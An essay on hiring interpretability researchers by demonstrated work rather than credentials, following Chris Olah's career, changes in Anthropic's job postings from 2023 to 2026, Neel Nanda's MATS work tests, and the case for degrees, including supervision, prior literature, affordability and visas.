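# Hiring interpretability researchers on demonstrated work instead of credentials

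## Chris Olah's career and what his team asks of applicants

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out which algorithms a trained neural network has learned by studying the network's internal parts. Engineers choose an architecture and training data, and training then adjusts the network's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the network can translate text or classify images. Its makers did not write the algorithms it uses and cannot say how it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities in order to reach "concrete scientific and engineering goals". People also commonly compare the work to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program without its source code.

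A small experiment gives an idea of the daily work. The individual units inside a language model are hard to interpret because the model packs many concepts into the same units, a problem called superposition. To get around it, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, which redescribes the model's activity as a long list of "features", with only a few active at any moment. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, Jack Lindsey took the features from one layer of a four-layer model, set each one to zero or doubled it, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. In the preliminary results, they got worse by more than chance would explain, so the model seemed to be using the features. Work like this draws on programming, statistics and experimental science.

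Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, employs a large share of professional interpretability researchers. Chris Olah, who leads its interpretability research, has no university degree. Since at least 2023, he and his colleagues have told applicants that a career in another field, together with evidence of real work, can substitute for a career in machine learning. They thus distinguish demonstrated work, which an employer can inspect (such as a replicated paper, an experiment or a piece of software), from credentials. A credential is a formal mark of training or standing, such as a degree or a peer-reviewed publication, that an employer can check without judging the work itself.

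The usual phrase for people who benefit from such a policy is "non-traditional background", and it runs together three situations:

- **A career in another field.** An astronomer or a biologist moves into AI research.
- **No PhD.** This describes a great many software engineers, whatever their first degree.
- **No degree.** The applicant never finished university, or never went.

An employer can accept people who have changed fields but reject people without degrees, or the reverse. An astronomer with a doctorate who has changed fields still has academic credentials. Olah, by contrast, has neither a PhD nor a bachelor's degree, but he has worked in machine learning for nearly his whole career.

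### Olah's route

Olah described his career path in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. He left university early on, at first for a year, to support an acquaintance through a criminal trial that ended in acquittal. In 2012 he won a Thiel Fellowship, which pays people under 20 to work on ambitious projects instead of studying. His fellowship lasted two years and paid $100,000, and he told other people the choice was reversible because he could return to university afterwards.

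Olah valued the fellowship's endorsement more than its money. He said that adults who had been unsupportive "totally came around" once a third party had backed him. The fellowship served some of the same purpose as a degree because it showed that a selective outside body had vouched for him, which anyone could check without reading his work.

He learned machine learning informally, first under Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about neural networks, and then during two years as an intern at Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group. 80,000 Hours says he spent four years at Google Brain. He was second author of the 2015 article that launched DeepDream, a program whose hallucinatory images became famous well outside the field. He also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential early research agenda, and helped found *Distill*, a journal for clear explanations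 of technical ideas. He then led the interpretability team at OpenAI until December 2020, when he left with several colleagues to help start Anthropic.

By the time Olah was recruiting for his own team, he had a public record that an employer could judge directly. He tells most people who ask that they should go to university rather than copy him.

### The first recruiting statements, 2023 and 2024

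In July 2023 Olah posted a recruiting thread on Twitter. His team wanted people with "deep scientific or engineering experience" who had also engaged with the field's problems in some nontrivial way, such as by replicating published results or running their own experiments. He wrote that most of the team had come from earlier careers in physics, mathematics, biology, neuroscience, data visualization and software engineering, and that a lack of interpretability experience shouldn't discourage anyone from applying.

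The encouragement and the requirement are compatible, because applicants needed to have tried some interpretability work but did not need to have held a job in the field. Olah did not mention a degree in either half of the requirement, although deep scientific experience is hard to get outside a doctoral program. A reader without a PhD would probably have found it easier to qualify through engineering experience.

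A shortage of specialists explains part of this openness. In the April 2024 notes, Olah and four colleagues estimated that the whole field had perhaps 50 full-time positions. Their own team had 17 people, about a third of the field. It had hired 10 people during 2023 and expected to keep growing substantially into 2025. A team growing that fast in such a small field can't fill its openings with experienced specialists unless it hires a large share of the people at other labs. Hiring physicists and software engineers was therefore a necessity as well as a preference. The figures don't show whether Anthropic would have made the same choice if many trained interpretability graduates had been available.

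Anthropic's job postings from the same month gave more exact requirements for the team's two main technical roles. In *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, the company looked for a "strong track record of scientific research (in any field)" and some previous work on interpretability. In *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, it looked for "significant software engineering experience" and a wish to learn more about interpretability research, but did not require previous work on the subject.

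Beyond that, the two lists differ mostly in the temperament they describe. Anthropic wanted scientists who were comfortable with messy experiments in a field whose "first textbook is years away", and willing to write up their results even when they found nothing. It wanted engineers who enjoyed pair programming and picked up work outside their job description. Both roles required familiarity with Python and involved designing and running experiments, since Anthropic then expected all its technical staff to contribute to both research and engineering. The advertised salaries started at $280,000 for either role and went up to $600,000 for scientists and $520,000 for engineers.

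Neither posting had an education requirement, but a degree could raise the salary offered. An employee's place in the salary range would depend on factors including past work experience, "relevant education", and performance in interviews or in a work trial, which is a paid period of work similar to the job.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

By April 2025 the team was giving separate advice to engineers and to researchers who wanted to join. In "So You Want to Work in Mechanistic Interpretability?", published in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Sam Zimmerman wrote that the field needs a mix of skills that many common career paths don't provide. In the team's experience, engineers often need to spend time on the fundamentals of machine learning and the particular difficulties of basic science. Academics often have little experience with large, complicated codebases or fast research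 in teams. Zimmerman suggested that academics fix bugs or add tests in established open-source projects, where more experienced developers would review their code.

Zimmerman's advice bears on the argument about credentials because it treats academic research, like software engineering, as a background with a predictable gap. He recommended that academics fill theirs by producing a public piece of work. Anthropic has since linked to the post from its advertisement for scientists, as a guide to the skills it looks for and how to prepare.

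The postings also changed. By June 2025, Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Interpretability* posting had replaced "significant" experience with a number of years, and the January 2026 version kept the same terms. Anthropic had rewritten the posting by April 2026, and in August 2026 it added a new role for the team, *Software Engineer, Infrastructure, Interpretability*. The scientist posting, *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, had changed much less as of its January 2026 version.

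| Posting | Main experience sought | AI or interpretability research | Education line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist, April 2024 | Strong research record in any field | Some interpretability work | None |
| Scientist, January 2026 | Strong research record in any field | Some interpretability work | Bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience |
| Engineer, April 2024 | Significant software engineering | A wish to learn | None |
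| Engineer, June 2025 and January 2026 | 5–10+ years building software | Some experience contributing to empirical AI research | Bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience |
| Engineer, April 2026 | 5–10+ years building software | None required | Bachelor's degree or an equivalent combination of education, training and/or experience |
| Infrastructure engineer, August 2026 | Significant experience with secure, scalable infrastructure | None required | Same as April 2026 |

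The team's job postings once had no education line, but by June 2025 Anthropic required "at least a Bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience". A person without a degree could therefore qualify, though the company did not spell out what counted as equivalent. The 2026 wording broadened the exception to include training, and it lets applicants show that their field is relevant through coursework, training or professional experience. The practical effect of these changes may be small, because the same sentence appears in Anthropic's postings for other teams and looks like company boilerplate.

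The more interesting change came in April 2026, when Anthropic told engineers who had never worked on interpretability that curiosity about the research was welcome, "though no research experience is required!" It repeated that phrase in its infrastructure posting in August. In April it also explained why the engineers' skills would carry over. Training the networks that extract features looks a lot like training a language model, with stable jobs running across thousands of chips. The team also runs its own version of the software that serves a model, so that researchers can edit the model's internal activity while it computes an answer.

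Anthropic stopped asking engineers for research experience at about the time it stopped advertising the role as a research job, so the change does not necessarily mean that the team lowered its bar. Anthropic had not asked for research experience in its 2024 advertisement for engineers either, so it was partly dropping a condition it had added since then. The job had also narrowed. In 2024 an engineer on the team would design experiments and help to reverse-engineer models, and as late as January 2026 the first duty listed was to implement and analyze research experiments. By April that duty was gone, and the list covered infrastructure, performance problems, tools for researchers, and help in turning research methods into safety audits with real deadlines.

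The team's priorities explain the shift. Engineering had become a bottleneck, according to the April posting. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that over the previous year the team had moved away from its long-term program to fully decompose networks into understandable parts. It now favored work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehavior and tracing its causes. A team that audits new models needs people who can keep large systems reliable, and many such people have never written a paper.

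Anthropic made no similar concession for scientists. It required a research record in any field plus some interpretability work in April 2024, and used the same wording in January 2026. By then, the pay gap between the two roles had closed, and both were advertised at $315,000 to $560,000.

### Other doors at the same company

Anthropic does not describe every job this way. Its *Research Engineer, Pre-training* listing, for a London role on the team that builds new language models, gives an "Advanced degree (MS or PhD)" in computer science, machine learning or a related field as the first qualification. The same page also includes the standard line about a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. This conflict is a reason not to rely too heavily on the standard line in any listing. A team's own list of qualifications is better evidence of whom it wants. The absence of advanced degrees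 from the interpretability team's list is therefore significant, because a neighboring team chose to ask for one.

Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* is a four-month position from October 2026 for experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. Here, too, candidates must hold or be completing a PhD, or have equivalent research experience. Anthropic accepts experts from a wide range of fields for this position but is fairly strict about academic standing, which shows why the two requirements need separate names.

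Some interpretability roles are less open to applicants from other fields. Anthropic collected expressions of interest for *Research Manager, Interpretability* when no such post was open, and it wanted candidates with at least two to five years of experience managing technical teams and a background in machine learning, AI or a related technical field. A biologist with a strong publication record might therefore be suitable for the scientist role but not this one.

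Two of Anthropic's temporary programs recruit at opposite ends of the range of experience. The Anthropic Fellows Program offers four months of funding and mentorship for AI safety research, and Anthropic opened it to promising technical people "regardless of previous experience". The Anthropic Residency, which took applications until November 22, 2026, is for professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and senior ("staff-level") engineers. It requires no background in machine learning because, as Anthropic explained in terms similar to Olah's thread three years earlier, many senior researchers in the field started out as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists or software engineers. Residents stay for between six weeks and six months, at a rate equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Anthropic is clearly willing to pay people from outside the field if they have already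 proved themselves somewhere.

The interpretability team's permanent jobs resemble the Residency much more than the Fellows Program. The documents strongly support the claim that the team is open to scientists and engineers from other fields, and none of its postings requires a PhD. But a strong record of scientific research usually means a PhD or something close to one, and five to ten years of building software is a substantial career. People with no degree can apply under the words "or equivalent experience", but Anthropic has not published how many of them it has hired. Olah's own position doesn't show whether the team hires such people, since he co-founded the company and did not answer a job advertisement. Anthropic does tell applicants that strong candidates will not always meet every qualification. Even so, a self-taught beginner with one good replication would meet only half of what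 Olah asked for in 2023.

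## The case for judging applicants by their work

The arguments for hiring on demonstrated work come mostly from two people without PhDs, Olah and Neel Nanda. Nanda once worked under Olah at Anthropic and now leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Their claims concern the state of the field, the value of unusual skills, the nature of the daily work, and how easily an employer can assess ability directly. Most of these claims would justify hiring someone with a doctorate in another field, such as astronomy, but fewer would justify hiring someone who never went to university.

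### A field without a textbook

A degree is most useful to an employer when the course taught roughly what the job requires. In 2024, Anthropic told applicants that the field's first textbook was years away, which in effect meant that no such course existed. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah gave an idea of how little there was to teach. The largest circuit (a group of connected units that together perform some computation) that researchers had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models already had hundreds of billions.

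In July 2025 Nanda told 80,000 Hours that interpretability research sometimes feels like an attempt "to invent a new scientific field". Earlier that year Sharkey and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and Harvard, published a long survey of the field's open problems. Nanda, a coauthor, advises newcomers not to defer to the survey too much, because opinionated researchers each wrote their own sections. He also says the field has no agreed definition of mechanistic interpretability.

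By 2025, however, beginners had review articles, free coding tutorials and good software libraries to learn from, so the remark about the textbook is less true than it was. But Nanda advised spending at most a month of full-time work on the basics before starting research, and that much study hardly requires a degree.

The field also changes direction faster than a doctoral program can. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described his team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to safety problems that researchers can test on today's models. He grew more pessimistic about the ambitious approach in mid-2024, according to his profile on the website of MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Anthropic's team reported a similar change in December 2026. A student who began a five-year doctorate on reverse-engineering in 2021 would have finished just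 as two of the main employers were losing interest in it.

All of this is a good reason not to require a degree or a publication record in interpretability, but a much weaker reason to ignore degrees altogether. Where there is no textbook, researchers have to design experiments without much guidance, and people often learn how to do that during a doctorate in physics or neuroscience. Even that training transfers imperfectly, and Nanda tells experienced researchers from other fields to expect to relearn some of their instincts.

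### Rare combinations of skills

Olah attributes his early success to combining two skills that few other people had together, knowledge of machine learning and the ability to draw. He described this to 80,000 Hours in terms of a "Pareto frontier", an idea from economics. A person is on the frontier if nobody else is at least as good at both skills and better at one of them. The best machine learning researcher is at one end and the best illustrator is at the other. Someone who is good at both, but not the best at either, can also be on the frontier if hardly anyone else has combined them.

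Many of Olah's early contributions were illustrations of complicated ideas. He was neither an exceptional artist nor exceptionally knowledgeable about machine learning, but he thought that "very plausibly, for a while", he was the best in the world at the intersection. Universities and employers train many people to excel at one recognized skill, so competition there is fierce. But a list of 100 skills contains 4,950 pairs, and most of those pairs will have few serious competitors.

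Olah acknowledged that most pairs of skills will be useless, so a person needs some judgment about which to combine. He thought that web development plus science was underrated. Scientists tend to reduce their data to summary statistics because those are easy to plot, so they see only what the summary preserves. A scientist who can build an interactive tool can look through the data in other ways and may notice things that an average would hide. He suspected that machine learning researchers were missing a lot by not building more of these tools.

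He also told a story about the physicist Richard Feynman, which he had heard second-hand and said he might be getting slightly wrong. Feynman sometimes solved integrals that his colleagues couldn't, because he didn't know the standard techniques well and used odd ones of his own. His methods helped because his colleagues had already tried the usual ones, not because his were better in general. For a hiring manager, this implies that a team of nine people with the same training would gain more from someone trained differently than from a tenth person like them.

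The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, wondered whether people with odd combinations of skills fall between disciplines, and whether only the Bay Area appreciates them. Olah conceded that the second point might be true, but said the oddness stops mattering much once an organization is getting value from the combination. This only helps people who have already had a chance to show that value, so the argument depends on employers looking at applicants' work.

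The advantage of a rare combination of skills also fades as more people acquire it, and Olah was describing a time when Google Brain had about 30 people. AI systems speed this up. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that language models were already very good at lowering the barriers to entering a field, and they have become much stronger since. A middling second skill is probably worth less now than it was to Olah.

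The argument strongly supports recruiting from other fields, but it has little bearing on degrees. Olah himself pointed out that a person can get a PhD and still have an unusual mix of skills.

### Taste, technique and the need for engineers

Olah divides research ability into taste, which is the ability to choose good problems and good ways of approaching them, and technique, which is the ability to carry out the work. For a chemist, technique means handling glassware, and for a machine learning researcher it means training models, programming well and managing computations across many machines.

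He considers taste harder to learn than technique because the feedback is slow. A researcher may have to finish a project to find out whether it was worth starting. As a shortcut, he suggests listing possible problems and asking a mentor to rate each from one to ten. To learn technique, he recommends working closely with people who have it, especially through pair programming, because much of what they know is hard to pass on any other way.

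Interpretability research at a large lab takes a lot of technical skill. If a model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as 10,000 two-byte numbers at every layer, recording a single layer's activity over a billion tokens takes 20 terabytes, and large models have dozens of layers. Researchers then have to train a sparse autoencoder on those recordings. This work isn't conceptually deep, but a team has to do it reliably to study the models that matter most for safety.

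Anthropic probably expected the team's engineers to do research as well because of how the research proceeds. Nanda says he and others often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on, before they have a clear hypothesis to test. He advises beginners to aim for a new plot every few minutes when the experiments are quick to run. A scientist who had to ask an engineer for each plot would lose most of that speed, and an engineer who didn't understand the experiment would struggle to tell a surprising result from a bug.

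Nanda says weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team rejects candidates who otherwise seem promising.

The idea of a single job fits Anthropic's 2024 team better than its 2026 team, because the company has removed experiments from the engineers' listed duties. But the need for engineers has only grown, and it is a stronger argument for hiring people without a PhD than either of the previous two. Engineers learn the relevant skill by building and maintaining large systems, which few doctoral students do. The same reasoning applies in principle to engineers with no degree, but they need several years of experience with large codebases, so an earlier employer or the maintainers of an open-source project must first have taken a chance on them.

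### Inspecting ability directly

Employers rely on credentials partly because judging work takes a lot of time and money. In some sciences an experiment takes a year and a laboratory, so employers can't ask applicants to run one. But in interpretability, a beginner can do a small but real piece of research in a few days on a rented processor.

One of Nanda's practice exercises shows the scale of the work. The student has an AI model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, feeds them to a small language model, and subtracts the small model's average internal activity on the sad prompts from its average on the happy ones. The result is a list of numbers called a steering vector. The student adds this vector to the small model's activity as it writes, then has another model rate whether the text has become happier.

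Nanda says hiring managers make uncertain decisions with little information, and every applicant wants to look like a perfect fit, so managers look for evidence that is hard to fake. He therefore calls public research a newcomer's best credential, whether it was done in a prestigious PhD program or alone. He told 80,000 Hours that a substantial contribution to a useful open-source library often interests him more than membership of a particular lab.

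Formal marks of quality are also less reliable than they look. Olah cited an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which two separate groups of reviewers judged some of the same submissions. If one group accepted a paper, the other had only a 50% chance of accepting it. He added that this is less bad than it sounds, because the conference accepts fewer than half its submissions.

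Nanda uses this approach to choose the researchers he mentors through MATS. In the round that closed in August 2025, he asked each applicant to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem, either from a long list he supplied or one they found themselves. General study beforehand didn't count toward the limit. Applicants then sent him a write-up of what they had learned and an executive summary, for which they could take up to two more hours. He also accepted existing interpretability work but held it to a higher standard.

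Ideally, he learns something new from an application. The applicant proposes a hypothesis about a model, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains that evidence clearly. Because applicants choose the problem, he can see some of their taste as well as their technique. He also looks for skepticism, and says more generally that he thinks well of researchers who publish careful negative results and poorly of those who oversell. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant's account of an earlier round, quotes his comment that his process had no interviews and relied heavily on the work task.

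After the task, about 32 applicants go on to a paid five-week online program, which ends with a two-week research sprint in pairs. Nanda picks about eight of them, based largely on the sprint, for 12 weeks of in-person research in which each pair writes a paper. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) lists the same stages and numbers for the next round, with applications due on December 23, 2025.

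Nanda strongly encouraged applicants to use AI for both coding and writing, because researchers use these tools and he wanted to know how well applicants would do as researchers. Applicants remained responsible for the quality of the result, and he warned that he would reject documents that read like careless AI output. MATS as a whole is stricter. For the cohort starting in January 2027, MATS's *Frequently asked questions* forbids applicants to write any part of an application with a language model unless a specific work test or form allows it. Nanda's approach makes sense only if good and bad researchers still produce visibly different work when they all have the same assistant. As models do more of the research, 12 hours of output will be weaker evidence of the applicant's ability.

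The process grew out of a smaller one in August 2022, when Nanda, then an independent researcher, advertised for one assistant at $50 an hour. Candidates first emailed him about their background and interests, in as little as a paragraph. He then chose among them with a paid trial of ten hours a week for two weeks, during which they picked a research idea and tried to make progress on it. The 20 hours match the maximum in his later task, but in 2022 he screened people before asking for the work and paid them for it. In 2025 every applicant did the work first, and stipends began only with the online program. This opens the test to people whose emails would not have impressed him, but makes applying harder for anyone with a demanding job or children. He tried to make the exercise worth doing even for those he rejected.

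Nanda expected the 2022 process to be "extremely noisy" and said much the same of the later one. Twenty hours in a notebook also show little about how well someone can work in a codebase shared by hundreds of colleagues, which labs need. Nanda's own team turns down candidates who lack that kind of engineering skill.

MATS assesses applicants to its other empirical projects more conventionally, with a 20-minute reasoning test followed by one or two standard assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours. Mentors may add their own interviews and work tests, and MATS contacts references for some candidates.

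Direct inspection is the only argument that applies equally to all three kinds of non-traditional background. A self-taught applicant can submit the same write-up as a professor. But Nanda is choosing people to train, and a lab filling a permanent job may reasonably want to see more than one short project.

### Whether a PhD is worth the years

Nanda and Olah both apply this reasoning to the choice many applicants face between a doctorate and going straight into research. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, with a laugh, that the most important thing for his career was "not wasting five years of my life in a PhD". Elsewhere he admits that his own path biases him and gives a more balanced view. He says a PhD offers great autonomy and good practice in setting a research agenda, which is harder to get in industry. But it takes four to six years that could be spent gaining direct experience, the pay is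 poor, supervision varies wildly, and the pressure to publish can discourage people from admitting the limits of their work.

His estimate of how much he would have lost depends on timing. He entered a tiny field just before it grew, and he says people in such a field can quickly become some of its most experienced members, for reasons that have little to do with their ability. Five years away from interpretability would have set him back far more in 2021 than it would someone entering a settled discipline.

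Olah told 80,000 Hours that people should compare particular research groups rather than a PhD with industry, and ask where they would learn most from the people around them and do the best research. He thought the answer was quite often a doctoral program, because it offers more mentorship than the jobs open to that person. Nanda agrees that mentorship is what matters, and that differences between individual supervisors and managers outweigh the difference between academia and industry. He suggests that doctoral students look at other opportunities at least every six months and be willing to leave before they finish.

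A degree is therefore a poor way for an employer to judge what someone learned, since two people with the same degree may have had very different training. But this doesn't show that training is dispensable. Olah had no university supervisor, but he says that Michael Nielsen treated him much like a graduate student for six months or a year, and that this helped him mature a great deal as a researcher. Both men's arguments give little support to an applicant who has neither a degree nor such a mentor.

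## The case for degrees and formal training

The case for formal training is strongest for applicants without a mentor. A doctoral student spends years choosing problems, running experiments and writing up the results, while a more experienced researcher points out mistakes. Someone learning alone may work on a question for months before discovering that it was not worth asking.

### Years of supervision

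Jan Leike argued for formal training in 2018, when he was a research scientist on DeepMind's safety team. *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) records his advice to study computer science and mathematics, publish at least one paper, and then take a PhD in machine learning. He had noticed that people who tried to work as independent safety researchers early on tended not to succeed. He thought the many free courses and papers already available didn't teach research skills.

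Leike cared more about the skills than the certificate, and described the PhD as a set of related skills. He accepted equivalent experience, such as a residency at Google Brain, and said research engineers did not strictly need a PhD. He also thought undergraduate degrees select for people who can learn what is already understood, whereas researchers have to deal with what nobody understands. If he is right, a bachelor's degree, which Anthropic names in its standard line, is fairly weak evidence of research ability.

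Olah's career fits Leike's advice better than his lack of a degree suggests. Michael Nielsen was writing a textbook on neural networks in Toronto, where Olah lived, and ran a seminar series to practice for it. Olah's time with Nielsen and his internship at Google Brain gave him two and a half to three years of close contact with experienced researchers, nearly as long as a short European doctorate. He told 80,000 Hours that he was lucky, and that the field was easier to enter when it was small. Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher, also accepted him as a PhD student after Olah spent about a week on his email to him, but Olah didn't take the place.

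An employer can supervise people after hiring them, for example through the pair programming that Olah recommends. But this takes up the time of senior researchers, who are scarce in a young field. A lab that hires people with less training has to provide supervision that a university would otherwise have provided, so it can take on only a few of them at a time.

### What other laboratories ask for

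Leike said in 2018 that employers usually required a PhD for research posts. Some still did in 2025, when Google DeepMind required a PhD and a strong publication record for its *Research Scientist, Interpretability of LLMs* role. That same year, it also advertised for a new applied interpretability group within its safety team, and said the ideal candidate would have machine learning engineering experience and have done some hands-on interpretability research.

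The 2026 advertisements were more open to candidates without a PhD. Google's *Research Scientist, Mechanistic Interpretability, Special Projects* role was open to people with a PhD or "equivalent practical experience", provided they had submitted at least one scientific publication. Google counted submissions to public repositories, so a paper that no journal had accepted could qualify. OpenAI looked for a PhD or research experience in a relevant field for its *Researcher, Interpretability* role.

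OpenAI's safety teams differ on whether their job listings mention a degree. In August 2026, the company listed none for its *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* role, which involves studying whether a model's written reasoning is a reliable guide to its behavior. It wanted people who had trained, evaluated or debugged large models. For its *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* role, it listed "a Ph.D. or other degree" and at least four years of research engineering.

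Anthropic is therefore less unusual than it might seem. By May 2026, it had extended its broader wording on education to the interpretability scientist role, and the salary range had risen to $350,000–$850,000. Another Anthropic team told candidates they did not need "formal certifications or education credentials", although the same page included the company's usual wording on education.

Leike's advice therefore no longer matches the formal requirements. It may still be good advice, since a job advertisement doesn't show which applicants get hired.

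### Knowledge of earlier work

Some academics complain that mechanistic interpretability researchers have repeated other people's work. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the problem to the field's history. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for research on image models, where the approach was new. In 2021 he and his colleagues turned to language models, which researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been analyzing since at least 2016. The NLP researchers had held their own interpretability workshop since 2018.

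Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether, and were often worried that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their results on blogs, forums and chat servers. Many academics were unaware of this growing second community, whose members often didn't know the academic literature. Popular guides for beginners began their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022.

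A newcomer who has never read the literature on probing could easily repeat its mistakes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal activity. If it succeeds, the model seems to represent that property. But academics found that, in badly designed experiments, many probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. The probes were learning the task themselves, so researchers needed better baselines. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that many of the old criticisms of probing also apply to sparse autoencoders, including the need to check that a feature affects the model's behavior.

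Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher, made a similar complaint in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* (2023) and named Olah's work. He argued that "superposition" overlaps heavily with what deep learning researchers had studied as "entanglement" since 2012. Another group had used the word "superposition" in 2016 for words with several meanings. Casper wrote that articles Olah led in 2017 and 2020 barely engaged with the earlier research, though he found a 2022 paper from Anthropic much more thorough. He had also often heard people advise junior researchers to dive into projects and not spend much time reading. Nanda's suggestion of spending at most a month on the basics could also leave beginners unaware of earlier research if they never go back to the literature.

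Someone who reinvents a method without learning how it failed the first time misses the most useful part of the earlier work. Still, a commenter on Casper's post was partly right that reinventing and reframing ideas is valuable in itself, and Olah makes the same point with his story about Feynman. Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with real discoveries and with much of the field's popularity.

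The complaint is about a research community rather than any hiring policy, and it has little to do with degrees. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort researchers by the community through which they entered the field. A doctorate in astronomy doesn't teach probing, so the criticism applies at least as much to the scientists Anthropic recruits from other fields as to people who left university. It wouldn't apply to someone without a degree who had followed the NLP workshops. A doctorate in the right subject does help, because supervisors and reviewers notice missing citations. An employer could test for the same knowledge by asking applicants how their project relates to earlier work.

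The two communities have also grown closer. The 2025 survey by Sharkey and colleagues has authors from both, including Casper. Another coauthor, Atticus Geiger, was among the first to apply activation patching to neural networks. In this technique, researchers copy internal activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe had cited it as a method whose academic origins newcomers overlooked. The survey appeared that September in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Two months later, another survey, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), described the clash as productive because it had pushed both sides to re-examine and combine their methods. These surveys are good evidence about established researchers, but weaker evidence about what beginners read.

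### Who can afford to show their work

Hiring on demonstrated work favors people who have time to produce it, such as those with enough savings to spend six months on unpaid research. When Olah told 80,000 Hours who might do well outside university, he added the condition that they be privileged enough to support themselves.

In his 2020 essay on university, Olah also writes that doing without a degree may be easier for a white man. A story about his time at Google suggests how. When he tried to make friends with PhD students there, they would call him "Dr. Olah" and ask to be his interns, because everybody assumed he had a doctorate. He told it as a story about loneliness, but strangers were also giving him the benefit of a credential he didn't have. They might not have assumed the same of a young woman or a Black man.

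Degrees also create barriers, and these can be higher. Leike estimated that a machine learning PhD takes five or six years in the United States and three or four in Europe, where students need a master's degree first. He called admissions extremely competitive and advised people to publish a paper before applying, so the doctoral route can also begin with unpaid research. But most doctoral students in the field receive at least a modest stipend. A person without savings may find a funded PhD easier to afford than a year of independent study.

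Employers can reduce the unfairness by paying for work tests, as Nanda did in 2022. But few can afford to pay every applicant, so they have to choose who gets the test, and they're most likely to fall back on credentials in a quick first screen. A short unpaid task followed by a longer paid one, roughly Nanda's later design, is a reasonable compromise.

### Substitutes for a degree

People who succeed without degrees have often collected other credentials. Olah had a Thiel Fellowship, then a two-year internship at Google Brain. He was also friends with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, when Amodei was a graduate student. He got the internship because he gave a talk at Google and Jeff Dean, a senior engineer there, offered to take him on. Dean had already seen some of his work, but most self-taught people never get the chance to give such a talk.

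Selective training programs now offer a more regular way into the field. Anthropic says its policies for full-time roles, including its minimum education policy, do not apply to its Fellows Program. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe MATS as a key point of entry for people from outside machine learning.

A fellowship has advantages over a degree as a credential, because it takes months instead of years and the fellow's work is close to the job. But it shares some of a degree's faults. Places are scarce, selectors make mistakes, and other employers may start to rely on the program's name instead of reading the applicant's work. If most applicants without degrees have to pass through a few such programs, the programs will control entry to the field much as universities do, but with far fewer places.

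### Visas

Even if an employer ignores degrees, a foreign hire may need one to get a visa. Olah told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that almost all US visas require an undergraduate degree. He was on a visa for people of extraordinary ability, presumably the O-1, which he thought was the main option for someone without a degree. During his Thiel Fellowship he had no visa and stayed in Canada, so he missed out on much of the other fellows' company.

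The O-1 is a temporary work visa. The employer or an agent files a petition with evidence that the person stands out in their field, such as awards, publications and press coverage. An applicant without a degree therefore still needs other credentials. A careful replication that impressed a hiring manager would count for little if nobody else had noticed it. The O-1 suits someone like Olah, whose early work became famous, much better than a promising beginner.

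The rules have also become harder to rely on. Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) reported that the government had extended a $100,000 entry fee for the H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, through September 2027. *Extraordinary ability or extraordinary marketing?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that more foreign professionals are now considering the O-1 instead, and that immigration lawyers are warning them about services that promise to build up an applicant's profile. The government therefore has to judge credentials that some applicants have bought.

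Applicants also have less room for error. Times of Oman's *US tightens immigration benefit processing rules* (2026) reported in August that immigration officers may now deny a poorly documented application without first asking for more evidence. In October, US Citizenship and Immigration Services proposed to stop deferring to its own earlier approvals when workers extend their stay, according to Law360's *Feds Propose More Scrutiny For Visa Extension Petitions*. The proposal covers O-1 holders (Colon, 2026, *USCIS to Discontinue Automatic Acceptance of Prior Approvals for Work Visa Renewals*), so a researcher who had already qualified might have to prove it again. Permanent residence is a separate process, but denials have risen sharply there too, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Political Wire's *Denials Soar for ‘Extraordinary Ability’ Visa Program* (2026).

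Anthropic employs an immigration lawyer and promises to make every reasonable effort to get a visa for anyone it offers a job, but it warns that it can't get one for every role and candidate. The scientist job is in San Francisco, with remote work only for exceptional candidates. A foreign applicant without a degree could therefore satisfy Anthropic's "equivalent experience" clause and still be unable to take the job. An astronomer with a doctorate would at least meet the degree requirement.

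### Why Olah recommends university

Olah told 80,000 Hours that almost everyone who writes to him asking whether to go to university should go. He said that people need the discipline to work hard without being made to if they are to benefit from doing something else, and that they often lack it. He guessed that this discipline mattered more than talent. He considered it a good sign if someone had already finished a large project of their own in software or science. Even among the Thiel fellows who thrived, some had completed an undergraduate degree before they turned 20.

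He had also underestimated what he was giving up personally. University makes it much easier for young people to find friends and romantic partners, and he called missing those opportunities a significant loss.

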